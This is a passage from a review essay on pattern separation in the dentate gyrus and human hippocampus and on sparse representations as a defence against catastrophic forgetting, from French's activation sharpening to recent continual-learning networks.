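Improvement with experience was also weaker here. Decoding of location from granule cell activity tended to improve over the five days, but not significantly (*p* = 0.07). The evidence that granule cell activity distinguishes environments better with experience therefore comes mainly from the first experiment, where the environments were easy to distinguish.

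Other results fit the theory less well. In both experiments, about a fifth of the granule cells with place fields had similar fields in both environments, compared with about 10% of medial axons in the first experiment and 5% in the second. A stricter classification in the second experiment gave 12% for granule cells and 4% for medial axons. So the dentate gyrus, the proposed pattern separator, had a larger share of cells that generalized than its main spatial input did. Many of these granule cells fired near the start and end of the track, where the two environments were most alike or where firing might simply depend on the distance to the end. Cholvin and Bartos suggest that inhibition may sort granule cells into ones that discriminate and ones that generalize. They also consider a simpler explanation, that each cell responds to particular sights and so fires in both environments wherever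 the view is similar.

They also looked for granule cells that responded to combinations of different kinds of cue, such as an odor and an object, and found none. Odor signals seemed to pass almost unchanged from lateral axons to a small group of granule cells. These findings are hard to reconcile with the idealized unit that fires only when ten different features are present, although a place field in a visual scene may depend on a combination of cues.

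The slow improvement is the hardest result to reconcile with the theory. The dentate gyrus is supposed to provide distinct codes for events that happen once, but in a new environment its code kept changing for three or four days. Cholvin and Bartos propose that the dentate gyrus provides a stable frame of reference for a place, which CA1 then combines with information that changes quickly. This may be right, but Marr's successors proposed a different role for the dentate gyrus. The first day's code, though worse than the later one, may still be good enough to store an event. Cholvin and Bartos did not test memory for single events. They also imaged inputs and outputs in different mice, so they could not follow how any one granule cell transformed its inputs.

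### Do human neurons separate patterns?

Surgeons sometimes implant electrodes in the brains of people with severe epilepsy to find where seizures begin. Fine wires at the tips can record single neurons, and since 2005 researchers have used them to find concept cells in the hippocampus and nearby regions. A concept cell fires for many different pictures of one particular person or place, such as an actor.

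Quian Quiroga (2020), in *No Pattern Separation in the Human Hippocampus*, argued from these recordings that the human brain stores memories without pattern separation, by activating several groups of neurons together, each representing one element regardless of context. The memory of meeting a friend in Paris would activate the friend neurons and the Paris neurons. The memory of meeting the same friend in Rome would activate the same friend neurons along with the Rome neurons, so the codes for the two memories would overlap.

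Suthana and colleagues replied in *Pattern Separation in the Human Hippocampus* (2021), and Rolls replied in *On pattern separation in the primate, including human, hippocampus* (2021). Rolls objected that a test of the theory should record from the dentate gyrus itself and use memories that people form in a single trial. Most studies of concept cells involved no such memory task, and in the one that came closest, patients often needed about six trials to learn the pairings. He also argued that the theory predicts overlap after learning. CA3 starts with separate codes for a person and a place. Once it has linked them, either one can bring back the whole memory, so a cell that fired only for the place may now also fire for the person.

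Quian Quiroga also argued that the brain doesn't have enough neurons for every combination of object and place. Rolls replied that this is irrelevant because the number of neurons does not appear in the formula for CA3's capacity. His reply shows that separation is feasible in humans, but not that it happens.

### The same person in two stories

Rey, Panagiotaropoulos and colleagues, including senior author Quian Quiroga, tested the question more directly in *Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses* (2025). For each session, they chose two people (or sometimes places) to which at least one of the patient's neurons responded, and put each in two short stories. In one story, the patient traveled to the Iguazu waterfalls at Christmas and met Jackie Chan, who liked their shirt; another put Chan in a different setting. Patients saw all four stories in mixed order, then recalled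 them from a cue, and repeated this 10 to 15 times.

Rey and colleagues recorded 737 units (single neurons, or small groups they couldn't tell apart) in the hippocampus and amygdala of nine patients. During the stories, 33 units responded to one of the two people or places, and one of these was the only unit of the 737 that responded differently in the two stories. A decoder using all the units identified the person correctly 84% of the time, but the story only 46% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The results during recall were similar, at 75% and 45%.

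This is a strong negative result for the cells they recorded. But they could not tell which part of the hippocampus each unit was in, and they excluded units that fired less than once in ten seconds, which would tend to exclude granule cells.

As a rough calculation, suppose human cells are as sparsely active as those of the rat, and each story has its own random code. If all 737 units had been in CA3, with 2.5% active for each story, there should have been about 70 cases of a unit responding to a story, and Rey and colleagues would surely have noticed them. If all the units had been granule cells, with 0.4% active, there should have been about 12 cases. If a tenth were granule cells, which may still be too high, there should have been about one. The experiment is therefore evidence against separated codes throughout the hippocampus, including in the areas that receive the dentate gyrus's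 output, but it provides very little evidence about the dentate gyrus itself.

The task may not have required separation anyway. The patients saw the four stories repeatedly in mixed order, and overlapping codes work well with that kind of training. Separation should matter most for events that happen once.

Bausch, Niediek and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct neuronal populations in the human brain combine content and context*, recorded far more neurons (3,109 in 16 patients) and found a few that did code combinations. Each trial began with a question, such as which of two things is bigger, followed by two pictures to compare. Most of the 597 neurons that distinguished the pictures did so regardless of the question. Another 200 neurons distinguished the questions, mostly regardless of the picture. Only 50 neurons, 1.6% of the total, responded to specific combinations of picture and question,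 though chance would have produced only about three such neurons. One, for example, fired for a train only when the question was which image was brighter.

Bausch and colleagues conclude that the human medial temporal lobe (the hippocampus and the areas around it) does only limited pattern separation, and mostly combines content and context by having separate groups of neurons fire together. Unlike Rey and colleagues, they could decode the context from the neurons' activity. But neither group could tell whether its electrodes were in the dentate gyrus, and Bausch and colleagues' patients went through 300 trials with only four pictures and five questions.

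### Cells that respond to one event

Other recordings support the opposite conclusion. In *Coding of episodic memory in the human hippocampus*, Wixted, Goldinger and colleagues (2018) showed 20 patients a long series of words, some twice, and asked whether each was new or old. If only a few neurons respond to each memory, averaging each neuron's responses to all old words will hide the effect. The researchers therefore pooled the responses of 243 hippocampal neurons and looked at the whole distribution.

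In the left hippocampus, responses to repeated words were more spread out than responses to new ones, and the difference came entirely from the strongest 2.5%. A typical neuron behind these responses fired strongly for two or three of the repeated words and for none of the others. The remaining 97.5% of responses were slightly weaker for repeated words than for new ones, as one would expect if a few strongly firing neurons inhibit the rest. The right hippocampus showed neither effect, perhaps because the task used words.

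This looks very much like the sparse code in the models, but the evidence is indirect. Each word appeared only twice, so Wixted and colleagues couldn't check whether the same neuron would respond to the same word again. They argue that this would be the wrong test, because a further repetition is a new event and may involve other neurons. That is a fair argument, but it makes the claim hard to refute. Sparse coding also doesn't guarantee pattern separation. Unrelated words already differ, so the experiment doesn't show that the hippocampus makes similar things less alike.

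In *Hippocampal neurons code individual episodic memories in humans*, Kolibius, Roux and colleagues asked patients to remember combinations of pictures. They found hippocampal neurons that responded to one combination both when patients learned it and when they recalled it. The response did not seem to come from any single element of the combination. This is closer to what Rey and colleagues looked for but didn't find.

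*Cellular code for mnemonic pattern separation in the human hippocampus* (Kurilenko, Mosher and colleagues, 2026) reports recordings of 3,506 neurons in 97 patients, who saw new images that resembled earlier ones and sometimes wrongly recognized them as old. Some neurons responded differently to these false recognitions than to correct ones, so the brain registered a difference that the patients did not report. The activity of other neurons matched the patients' answers. In the hippocampus, the activity of the neurons as a group predicted whether an image was really old. This is probably the best evidence yet for something like pattern separation in human cells. But neurons could signal whether an image is old without having a distinct code for each image, and only distinct codes would prevent one memory from overwriting another.

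*On the origin of memory neurons in the human hippocampus* (2025) offers a way to reconcile the two sides by proposing that a neuron starts out as an index for one whole episode. When later episodes overlap with the first, the neuron joins those memories too, until it responds to the element they share. For example, a neuron that first represented a particular evening with a friend would come to represent the friend. Rey and colleagues used people the patients already knew, many of them celebrities, so if this proposal is right, the neurons responding to those people would have become concept cells long before the experiment. Repeating the experiment with strangers would be a better test, and Rey and colleagues themselves call for it.

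### Scans and damage

Functional MRI can cover the whole hippocampus, but it measures changes in blood oxygen in small blocks of tissue, each containing a great many neurons. According to *Extra-hippocampal contributions to pattern separation*, the first fMRI evidence of pattern separation in humans came from a task in which people judged whether pictured objects belonged indoors or outdoors. Some objects appeared twice, and others closely resembled earlier ones. In most of the medial temporal lobe, the response fell for lookalikes as well as for exact repeats. In the dentate gyrus and CA3, which the scans couldn't resolve separately, the response to lookalikes was about as strong as the response to new objects. *fMRI signals of pattern separation in the neocortex and hippocampus* cites more recent studies that compare activity patterns across many blocks of tissue, some using stronger scanners.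 These studies also suggest that similar inputs overlap less in the hippocampus.

Rey and colleagues reasonably argue that two memories of one person in different places would activate the same person neurons but different place neurons. A scan would then show two different patterns, even though no cell had changed its response to the person. Scans probably can't settle the question unless they can distinguish this explanation from pattern separation.

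Damage to the dentate gyrus gives more direct evidence that it matters for behavior. Baker (2016) studied a man with a rare lesion limited to this region. He had trouble telling pictures he had studied from similar ones he hadn't. He was also more inclined than other people to recognize studied scenes from degraded pictures, as one would expect if CA3 kept completing patterns without separated input to constrain it. This is only one patient, and confusing similar pictures doesn't prove that a circuit has stopped separating its inputs.

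The disagreement is partly about what "pattern separation" means. Leal and Yassa, in *Integrating new findings and examining clinical applications of pattern separation*, define it as an ability to represent and store similar experiences independently, while the recordings in mice measure whether a circuit's outputs are less alike than its inputs. A person could have the ability without such a circuit. The human evidence shows fairly clearly that the hippocampus helps people tell similar memories apart, and that many of its cells respond the same way across contexts. It is still unknown whether human granule cells do what mouse granule cells do, because hardly anyone has recorded from an identified granule cell in a person who was remembering something.

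### Two learning systems

In *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex* (1995), James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed a reason for the brain to have one memory system with separated representations and another with overlapping ones. They took a network that had learned facts about plants and animals, such as that a robin can fly and a salmon can swim, and taught it about the penguin, a bird that swims but can't fly. When they trained it on the penguin alone, it learned quickly, but its knowledge of other animals suffered. When they mixed the penguin with the old examples, it learned much more slowly, with little damage to what it already knew.

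Complementary learning systems theory holds that a system that extracts general knowledge should learn in small steps from mixed examples. But an animal that finds a predator at a water hole needs to learn from that one encounter. The theory therefore proposes that the hippocampus stores each event at once in a sparse, separated code. Later, during rest and sleep, it reactivates the stored events, and the cortex learns a little from each, mixed with other experiences. This would explain why hippocampal damage often destroys recent memories but spares older ones, which the cortex has had time to learn.

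Under the first-order rule, a learner with separated codes can take larger steps, and so learn faster, than one with overlapping codes while doing the same damage per step. A code with half its units active would have to make corrections one twenty-fifth as large to do as little damage per step as a random code with 2% of its units active.

The cortex keeps its overlapping codes because they let it generalize, for example from a sparrow to a robin. In this proposal, mixed practice protects what the cortex already knows, while sparse coding helps only indirectly, by allowing new events to be stored elsewhere while the cortex slowly learns them.

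This limits how far the dentate gyrus can serve as a model for keeping values apart from skills. The experiments on granule cells concern places, objects and events, and none tested whether the circuit stores different kinds of knowledge in different cells. Cholvin and Bartos found that about 5% of the granule cells with a clear response responded to reward sites, but these were mixed in with cells that responded to odors, objects and places, and a reward site is very different from a value such as honesty. As far as anyone knows, the circuit separates by similarity. A broken promise and a bicycle repair would get different codes because they are different events, and so would two broken promises.

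Values and skills tend to be general. A person who values honesty applies it in unfamiliar situations, and a skilled cyclist can ride an unfamiliar bicycle. Most people acquire both from many examples over a long time, and even patients with severe amnesia can learn new motor skills. According to the 1995 account, such knowledge belongs mostly in systems that learn slowly and use overlapping codes. The closest parallel for protecting values in those systems while someone learns a new skill would be to keep separate records of past situations in which the values mattered, and to keep practicing them alongside the new material.

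## Semi-distributed representations in early connectionist networks

Robert French tried to get the benefits of both separated and overlapping codes in a single network, four years before complementary learning systems theory assigned them to different parts of the brain. He blamed catastrophic forgetting on overlap between hidden representations, so he wanted the network to develop semi-distributed ones. Extra practice did not seem to be an alternative. He noted that a backpropagation network forgets an association as quickly after practicing it 1,000 times as after practicing it 100 times.

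French took two existing models as evidence that semi-distributed codes work: Kanerva's sparse distributed memory and ALCOVE, a model of how people learn categories.

### A memory with a million addresses

Sparse distributed memory stores long strings of bits, each under an address that is also a long string of bits. Kanerva (1992), in *Sparse Distributed Memory and Related Models*, describes a version with 1,000-bit addresses and a million storage locations. Every location has its own random address, which never changes. When a string arrives, the memory compares its address with all million and activates each location whose address differs from it in at most 447 bits. Unrelated addresses differ in about 500 bits, so only about 445 locations qualify on average. (French used a slightly wider radius of 450 bits, which activates about 1,000.)

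Each location holds 1,000 counters, one for each bit of a stored string. To write a string, the memory adds 1 to the counter for each one bit and subtracts 1 from the counter for each zero bit at every active location. To read, it activates the locations near the requested address, sums their counters bit by bit, and outputs a one wherever the total is positive.

Two random addresses share an average of only 0.2 active locations. If the memory holds 10,000 strings, the total for any one bit therefore includes about 2,000 bits from other strings, which mostly cancel out, and 445 copies of the right bit, which all have the same sign. By Kanerva's formula, the sum of the 2,000 other bits has a standard deviation of about 53, so the total almost always gives the right bit.

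The noise grows with every string the memory stores. With the best choice of radius, a million locations can hold about 96,000 strings with one wrong bit in a thousand. Kanerva recommends storing far fewer, between 1% and 5% of the number of locations, because real cues are often inexact. Beyond the limit, the whole memory degrades, which is the saturation French described. At a million strings and the 447-bit radius, the same formula gives nearly one wrong bit in five for the oldest and newest strings alike, ignoring the limited range of the counters.

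Similar addresses activate many of the same locations, so the memory can generalize a little. Kanerva stored nine noisy copies of a picture of a circle, each at its own noisy address. When he used a tenth noisy copy as the cue, the memory returned a much cleaner circle. Some recent networks, such as the one in *Episodic looking* (2026), still use a fixed random projection to choose which units are active.

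### One hidden unit for each example

ALCOVE has a hidden unit for every training example. Kruschke, in *ALCOVE*, treats each example as a point in a space whose dimensions are features such as size or brightness, and places a hidden unit at that point. The unit's activation falls off exponentially with the distance between its own example and the current input:

activation = exp(−c · Σ tᵢ · |hᵢ − xᵢ|)

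Here hᵢ is the unit's position on dimension i, xᵢ is the input's position, and tᵢ is the attention weight on that dimension. The constant c, the specificity, sets how narrowly each unit responds. With c = 1, a unit at distance 1 from the input has an activation of 0.37, and with c = 3 it has only 0.05. French pointed out that broader responses make the representations overlap and interfere more.

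In ALCOVE, gradient descent on error adjusts the weights from the hidden units to the categories, as in an ordinary network. But a new example far from the old ones barely activates the hidden units that represent them, so it barely changes the weights from those units. *Human Category Learning* (1993) reports that a standard backpropagation network forgot old associations catastrophically when trained on new examples, and that ALCOVE did not.

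ALCOVE also learns how much attention to give each dimension. If size distinguishes two categories and brightness doesn't, the model learns to attend more to size and less to brightness. These attention strengths apply to every hidden unit, so a new task that shifted attention to other dimensions would change the codes of all the old examples. The protection against interference should therefore be strongest when old and new tasks depend on the same dimensions.

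Apart from this attention, neither model learns its hidden code. An input's similarity to fixed points determines which units are active, and learning changes only the connections from those units. An ordinary backpropagation network must also learn its hidden code, and later training can change that code. Lan and colleagues conclude that sparse codes reduce forgetting when a linear output layer uses fixed features, but are not guaranteed to do so when the hidden layer also learns, which is the harder case French was attempting.

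### Activation overlap

French measured the overlap between two representations by taking the smaller of the two activations at each hidden unit and averaging over all the hidden units. In his four-unit example, one input produces the code (0.2, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1) and another produces (0.2, 0.0, 1.0, 0.2). The smaller values are 0.2, 0.0, 0.9 and 0.1, so the activation overlap is 1.2 divided by 4, or 0.3. He suggested that the interference between two representations is directly proportional to this overlap.

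These two codes are nearly the same, even though their overlap is only 0.3. If only the output weights learn, the first-order rule implies that 89% of any correction to the second input's answer would carry over to the first. The overlap is low because the measure averages over all the units, including three that are almost silent in both codes. This weakness matters most for sparse codes, in which nearly all the units are silent.

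### Activation sharpening

To get a backpropagation network to develop semi-distributed codes, French added an extra step to training, which he called activation sharpening. For each training example, the procedure is:

1. Feed the input forward to the hidden layer and record the activations.
2. Pick the k most active hidden units and compute a slightly higher target for each, A_new = A_old + s · (1 − A_old). Compute a slightly lower target for every other unit, A_new = A_old − s · A_old.
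3. Treat the difference between the targets and the actual activations as an error, and adjust the weights from the input layer to the hidden layer to reduce it.
4. Feed the input through the whole network and do an ordinary backpropagation step.

The sharpening factor s was 0.2 in French's experiments. With k = 1, hidden activations of (0.6, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3) would get targets of (0.68, 0.40, 0.32, 0.24). Over many passes, sharpening tends to leave one unit very active and the others nearly inactive. It continues after the network has learned an association, so French hoped that well-practiced associations would become harder to erase.

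He tested the method on a network with eight input, eight hidden and eight output units. He trained it on eleven associations and then on a single new one. Afterward, he counted how many training cycles the network needed to relearn one of the original eleven. The table gives his averages over twenty runs, along with two properties of on-off codes with k active units out of eight.

| Units sharpened (k) | Cycles to relearn | Possible codes | Active units shared by two random codes |
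|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard training) | 330 | – | – |
| 1 | 81 | 8 | 12.5% |
| 2 | 53 | 28 | 25% |
| 3 | 175 | 56 | 37.5% |
| 4 | 326 | 70 | 50% |
| 5 | 346 | 56 | 62.5% |

French stopped every run at 500 cycles, so the slower averages may be too low.

The best version relearned the old association about six times as fast as the standard network, but relearning quickly is different from remembering. When French first retested the old association, at least one of the network's outputs was almost always wrong by more than 0.95, and he reported no better figure for the sharpened networks.

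Sharpening helps because, when a new association activates only two units strongly, the weights from the other six barely change. French kept the learning rate low and the sharpening factor relatively high so that a new code would become sparse before it disrupted much of what the network had already learned.

The benefit reverses because the network is so small. With four active units out of eight, two random codes share half of their active units on average, and with five, any two codes must share at least two. The activation overlap that French measured also rose again as he sharpened more units. With only one active unit, there are eight codes for eleven associations, so some associations must share a code. With two, there are 28 codes, and more than half of random pairs share no active unit.

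French proposed sharpening the smallest number of units that provides more codes than there are inputs to learn. For eleven inputs and eight hidden units, this rule gives two, which also worked best in the experiment. He considered the best number an open question, and a result from one small network is weak evidence for the rule.

### Democrats, Republicans and mavericks

Sharpening failed on the first larger problem French reported, in *Dynamically constraining connectionist networks to produce distributed, orthogonal representations* (1994). He trained a network with 16 inputs, ten hidden units and one output to identify the party of 50 members of the US Congress from their 1984 voting records. Then he invented ten "mavericks", who voted like one party on six key issues but belonged to the other, and trained the network on those ten alone.

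The network completely forgot the original fifty. With sparse codes, it took significantly longer to relearn them than a standard network. Sharpening four of the ten units reduced the relearning time only to that of the standard network.

According to French, the two parties' codes overlapped little on average only because they shared so many silent units. The remaining overlap was concentrated on a few very active units. When training on the mavericks changed the weights of those units, it disturbed the answers for both parties, and there were few other active units to compensate.

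Two pairs of codes can have the same activation overlap but interfere by different amounts, because French's measure divides by all the hidden units, not just the active ones. Suppose a network has ten hidden units, and two codes each activate two of them, with one in common. The activation overlap is 0.1, and half of any correction to one input carries over to the other. If each code instead activates five units, again with one in common, the activation overlap is still 0.1, but only a fifth of the correction carries over.

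This problem would have been less severe with random sparse codes, since two random codes with two active units out of ten share only 0.4 units on average. Sharpening instead strengthens whichever units are already most active. Nothing in the rule assigns different inputs to different units, so inputs that initially activate the same units most strongly can continue to do so. The dentate gyrus models avoid this partly by projecting the input onto a much larger population with random connections, whereas French's network compressed 16 inputs into ten hidden units.

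French concluded that the separation between representations predicts forgetting better than activation overlap does. By his account, well-separated codes always have low overlap, but low overlap does not guarantee good separation.

Much later, Ashley, Ghiassian and Sutton (2021) reported further evidence against activation overlap in *Does the Adam Optimizer Exacerbate Catastrophic Forgetting?*. They trained small networks to recognize two handwritten digits and then two others, using four variants of gradient descent, and measured overlap with the dot product instead of the smaller activation. Networks trained with one variant, RMSProp, retained by far the most accuracy on the old digits, yet had the second-highest overlap. The researchers concluded that overlap alone can't explain forgetting. This is consistent with the first-order rule, which assumes plain gradient descent. RMSProp rescales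 the step for each weight according to its recent gradients, so the same overlap can cause more or less forgetting.

Their results are also a reason for caution about French's results. RMSProp was best at retaining old knowledge, but plain gradient descent was best at relearning it, and French compared his networks only on relearning.

### Pushing codes apart when the answers differ

French's new method, context biasing, aimed for codes that use many units and are still well separated. The network remembers the correct answer and the hidden representation for the previous training example. After an ordinary backpropagation step on the current example, it computes *d*, the fraction of output bits on which the two correct answers differ. Each hidden unit then gets a target that depends on its activation for the previous example:

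- If its current activation is at least as high as before, A_new = A_old + dβ · (1 − A_old).
- If its current activation is lower than before, A_new = (1 − dβ) · A_old.

Here A_old is the unit's activation for the current example before the adjustment, and β is a constant, usually 0.2 or 0.5. As in sharpening, the network then adjusts the weights from the input layer to move the hidden activations towards their targets.

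Suppose β is 0.2 and the last two members of Congress belonged to different parties, so that *d* is 1. If a unit's activation is 0.6 and was 0.5 for the previous member, its target is 0.68. If it was 0.7 for the previous member, the target is 0.48. If both members belong to the same party, *d* is 0 and the method does nothing.

On the voting records, context biasing cut relearning time by more than half compared with standard training. The resulting codes used the whole hidden layer and differed clearly between Democrats and Republicans. The network also learned the original data somewhat faster. In a preliminary test, it made little difference whether French mixed the parties or presented all the Republicans before any Democrats.

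Sharpening makes every code sparse, whatever the input means, while context biasing separates two inputs only if they need different answers. In the earlier example, context biasing would push the penguin's code away from the sparrow's and leave the robin's alone. It is more precise, but it requires knowing the answers and compares each example only with the previous one. French tested it on one data set, which had a single output bit and which he chose because sparse codes had failed on it.

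### Does sharpening harm generalization?

French expected sharpening to make networks generalize less well because it forces the input through a bottleneck. When fewer units represent an input, less information about it reaches the output.

The psychologist Stephan Lewandowsky disagreed at a 1993 workshop summarized in French's *Catastrophic interference in connectionist networks*. He argued from theory and several simulations that semi-distributed codes can greatly reduce interference without any loss of generalization. He limited this claim to methods such as activation sharpening, which in his view lead to more robust final weights without changing how the hidden units respond to their inputs. He accepted that generalization suffers when a model reduces overlap by narrowing the range of inputs to which each fixed hidden unit responds. Raising the specificity in ALCOVE would narrow this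 range.

Lewandowsky also reduced interference by coding the inputs as −1 and 1 instead of 0 and 1. For example, the inputs (1,1,0,0) and (0,1,1,0) have a dot product of 1. With each 0 replaced by −1, they become (1,1,−1,−1) and (−1,1,1,−1), whose dot product is 0 because the two positions where they agree cancel the two where they differ. This separates the inputs before they reach the hidden layer, without making any representations sparse.

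Lewandowsky and his colleagues had shown that sparse codes barely change the overall level of activation in the output layer. French replied in 1994 that they should have looked at the pattern of output, which he argued changes a great deal. He gave the example of a network with eight inputs, three hidden units and five outputs that learns three associations. If sharpening gives each association its own hidden unit, the weights to the second and fourth outputs all become strongly negative, because those outputs are off in all three answers. They then stay off for any new input. The network can respond in only three dimensions instead of five, so it can't distinguish some inputs that an ordinary network could.

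Too few codes can also prevent a network from learning at all. French's example has two hidden units and three associations. If sharpening permits only the codes (1,0) and (0,1), two of the associations must share a code, and the network can't produce different outputs for them.

French's examples, which have only two or three hidden units, show that very sparse codes can lose information, but not how much accuracy a larger network would lose on new inputs. In the five-output example, French did not measure correctness, and a more varied response isn't necessarily more correct. If Lewandowsky's evidence concerned the overall level of activation, as French said, it could leave a loss of accuracy undetected, because a network can keep that level and still give wrong answers.

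### Prior knowledge

At the same workshop, Phil Hetherington presented a method that did not change the training rule. He first trained a network on a large number of items of the same type as those it would later learn in sequence. This virtually eliminated interference, again measured by relearning time. The network's existing knowledge constrained how it represented new items, and their codes overlapped less than in a network without this earlier training. Hetherington also reduced interference by continuing to train on the most recent items while introducing new ones.

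Language models still forget when they are fine-tuned, although this finding is encouraging for them because they learn from enormous amounts of text beforehand. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a language model with 1.5 billion parameters on 8,000 facts it already knew and 8,000 it didn't. Accuracy on other facts the model had known beforehand peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 percentage points as the model learned the new facts. Accuracy stayed stable when they left the new facts out of the training.

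They then varied the names in invented facts. After the model learned that Bergadena, a fictional place with a city-like name, is in Greece, it began to make mistakes about real cities such as Milan, and it forgot more as it learned more such facts. When the places had random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb42", it forgot almost nothing, even after a million new facts. Limited capacity alone would not explain this difference, because a million facts about random identifiers should then have done at least as much harm as a smaller number about city-like names.

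This is good evidence for French's basic claim in a far larger network than any he used. It also suggests a limit to Hetherington's claim. Pretraining may help a network give new items distinct codes, but the model still represents a new city much like the cities it already knows, and the damage occurs among those cities.

French (1997), in *Pseudo-recurrent connectionist networks*, no longer relied on a special rule to separate the codes. The model divided the memory into two networks, one for new learning and one for long-term storage. The storage network's responses to random inputs stand in for the old examples, and the other network is trained on these responses along with the new material. French reported that semi-distributed codes then emerged without any sharpening.

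## Sparse activations in deep networks

French had to add a training step to make his networks sparse. Most later designs build sparseness into the network, so only a few units can be active whatever the weights are. Four designs from before 2025 differ in what selects the active units, what is changed by training, and whether the network needs a signal identifying the current task.

| Design | What selects the active units | What training changes | Needs a task signal? |
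|---|---|---|---|
| Local winner-take-all (2013) | Competition within small, fixed groups | All the weights | No |
| Context-dependent gating (2018) | A fixed mask for each task | Weights of the units the mask leaves on | Yes |
| Fly model (2021) | Fixed random connections, then competition | Weights from the active units to the correct class | No |
| Network based on sparse distributed memory (2023) | Learned connections, then competition | Both layers, on top of a frozen image network | No |

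The setting in the last column makes a big difference to test scores. Suppose a network learns the handwritten digits in pairs, first 0 and 1, then 2 and 3, and so on. If the network is given the pair that a test image comes from, it only has to choose between two answers. In class-incremental learning, it has to choose among all the digits it has learned so far, which is much harder.

### Competition within small groups

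In a local winner-take-all layer, the units form fixed groups called blocks. *Local Competition and Uncertainty for Adversarial Robustness in Deep Learning* (2020) explains that each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs, and then the units in each block compete. In the simplest version, the unit with the largest sum passes it on and the others output zero. The losing units also receive no gradient, so their incoming weights don't change.

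The block size determines how sparse the code is. Blocks of two leave half the units active, so two random codes share half of their active units. Blocks of five reduce both fractions to a fifth, which is still far above the 2% in the earlier examples. *Compete to Compute* (Srivastava et al., 2013) introduced the method but tested it for forgetting only on handwritten digits split into two tasks, with the task identified at test time.

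### A random expansion copied from the fly

Fruit flies learn to associate odors with rewards and punishments in a brain region called the mushroom body. Shen, Dasgupta and Navlakha (2021), in *Algorithmic insights on continual learning from fruit flies*, based a network on this circuit. The fly's circuit performs Marr's expansion by connecting 50 types of input neuron to about 2,000 Kenyon cells, each of which adds up the signals from about six types, chosen roughly at random. An inhibitory neuron then applies a winner-take-all rule, silencing all but the most active 5%, or about 100 cells.

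In the model, the random connections are fixed, and learning changes only the weights from the Kenyon cells to the output units. Each class has one output unit. When an example of class j arrives, the rule adds β · φᵢ to the weight from each active cell i to output j, where φᵢ is the cell's activation and β is the learning rate. Every other weight stays the same, including those from the same active cells to other classes. The network needs no task signal, because the correct class determines which weights change.

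Shen and colleagues tested the model on 20 classes of digits and clothing, two at a time, with a single pass through the data. A separate network, trained on Japanese characters and then frozen, supplied the input features. Accuracy on a task fell by an average of 7 percentage points after the network learned the later tasks, compared with 27 points for elastic weight consolidation (EWC), a common method that penalizes changes to the weights most important for earlier tasks.

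They then tested the design with parts removed. With the sparse code and the fly's learning rule, the network got 75% of the images right at the end of training. With the sparse code and ordinary logistic regression, in which every output weight can change, it got 54%. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the figures were 41% and 21%. Two versions with a dense code averaged only 7% on the 20 classes, where guessing would give 5%. So the sparse code was essential here, and the learning rule added about 20 points.

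The rule helps because it never weakens a connection. Standard training also weakens the connections from the active units to the wrong classes. If a 3 and a 5 share many active units, training on 5s weakens the connections from those units to the answer "3". When Shen and colleagues added such weakening to the fly's rule, the network forgot more, especially when the digits looked alike.

They also proved that the weights for each class become proportional to the average code of its examples. This average does not depend on the order in which the examples arrive, and learning one class does not change the other classes' averages. This would protect old classes even with a dense code, if the averages differed enough to tell the classes apart.

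### A network based on sparse distributed memory

The storage locations in Kanerva's memory had fixed, random addresses. *Sparse Distributed Memory is a Continual Learner* (Bricken, Davies and colleagues, 2023) instead uses each hidden unit's incoming weights as its address and trains them with backpropagation. Of 1,000 or 10,000 hidden units, only the ten whose addresses best match the input stay active, and the network subtracts the eleventh unit's activation from each of theirs. The addresses and inputs all have length 1, and the units have no biases (constants added to their inputs), so no unit can stay active just because its weights are large.

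Bricken and colleagues tested the network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The network learned the classes two at a time. A frozen network, pretrained on a much larger collection of images, turned each photograph into 256 numbers. The sparse network was also pretrained on that collection. The table gives accuracy on all ten classes after training, with 10,000 hidden units.

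| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Standard network | 21% |
| EWC | 65% |
| Sparse network | 71% |
| Fly model | 82% |
| Sparse network with EWC | 86% |
| Standard network, all classes at once | 93% |

A network that classified the last two classes perfectly and got everything else wrong would score 20%, so the standard network had forgotten almost everything. Unlike EWC, the sparse network doesn't need a signal marking when one task ends and the next begins. The two methods work well together because sparse activity limits which units change, while EWC protects particular weights within those units.

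### Units that never activate

Winner-take-all rules can leave a layer with many dead units, which never activate for any input. If a unit's initial weights match none of the data well, it never wins, so it never receives a gradient and never improves. Dead units also make the code effectively denser. If only 100 of 1,000 units ever win and ten are active at a time, two random codes will share 10% of their active units on average, instead of the 1% they would share if all 1,000 were used.

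Bricken and colleagues reduced the problem by starting pretraining with every unit active and gradually lowering the number allowed to be active. They took the idea from brain development, in which the neurotransmitter GABA excites young neurons before it begins to inhibit them. A network with 1,000 units reached 63% accuracy with the gradual change and 35% without it.

The choice of optimizer (the variant of gradient descent) mattered even more. Accuracy fell to 23% with Adam and 20% with RMSProp, which both use running averages of past gradients. Adam's momentum can keep changing an inactive unit's weights based on old gradients, until the unit no longer wins for any input. Both optimizers can also make a very large change to a unit's weights when it becomes active again after a long time. Ashley and colleagues had found that RMSProp retained the most accuracy, but their networks had no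 winner-take-all rule.

Adding a bias to the hidden units also reduced accuracy to 20%, because a few units won every competition and each new task overwrote them. Adding a bias to the output units had the same effect, because training raised the biases of the newest classes and the network then assigned almost every input to those classes.

Bricken and colleagues had a more serious problem when they tried to train sparse layers together with the image network instead of freezing it. Many units died, and the network failed to learn continually. They think this was largely because the features kept changing, so units trained on the old features no longer matched the new ones. Their method works on top of a deep network that has finished learning, so it doesn't show how to protect the deep network itself.

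### A different set of units for each task

In 2018, Masse, Grant and Freedman introduced context-dependent gating, which selects units by task instead of by input. Each task has its own fixed mask that switches off many of the hidden units, and training changes the weights among the rest. *Neuromodulation-inspired gated associative memory networks* (2025) describes the result as a sparse subnetwork for each task that partly overlaps with the others. Examples of the same task use the same subnetwork, so the network can still generalize among them.

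*Theories of synaptic memory consolidation and intelligent plasticity for continual learning* (2024) reports that gating does poorly on its own but very well when combined with a weight-protection method similar to EWC. One possible reason is that each task does limited damage, but the damage accumulates. If each task uses a random fifth of the units, any two tasks share only a fifth of their active units, but ten later tasks will together use about 89% of the first task's units, and twenty will use almost 99%. The same applies to sparse codes for individual inputs. With 2% of the units active, 100 later items will use about 87% of the units that represent the first.

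The network needs the right mask for the task both during training and in use. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) notes that getting a network to infer the task has proven difficult, and that methods of this kind often assume the task is always clear.

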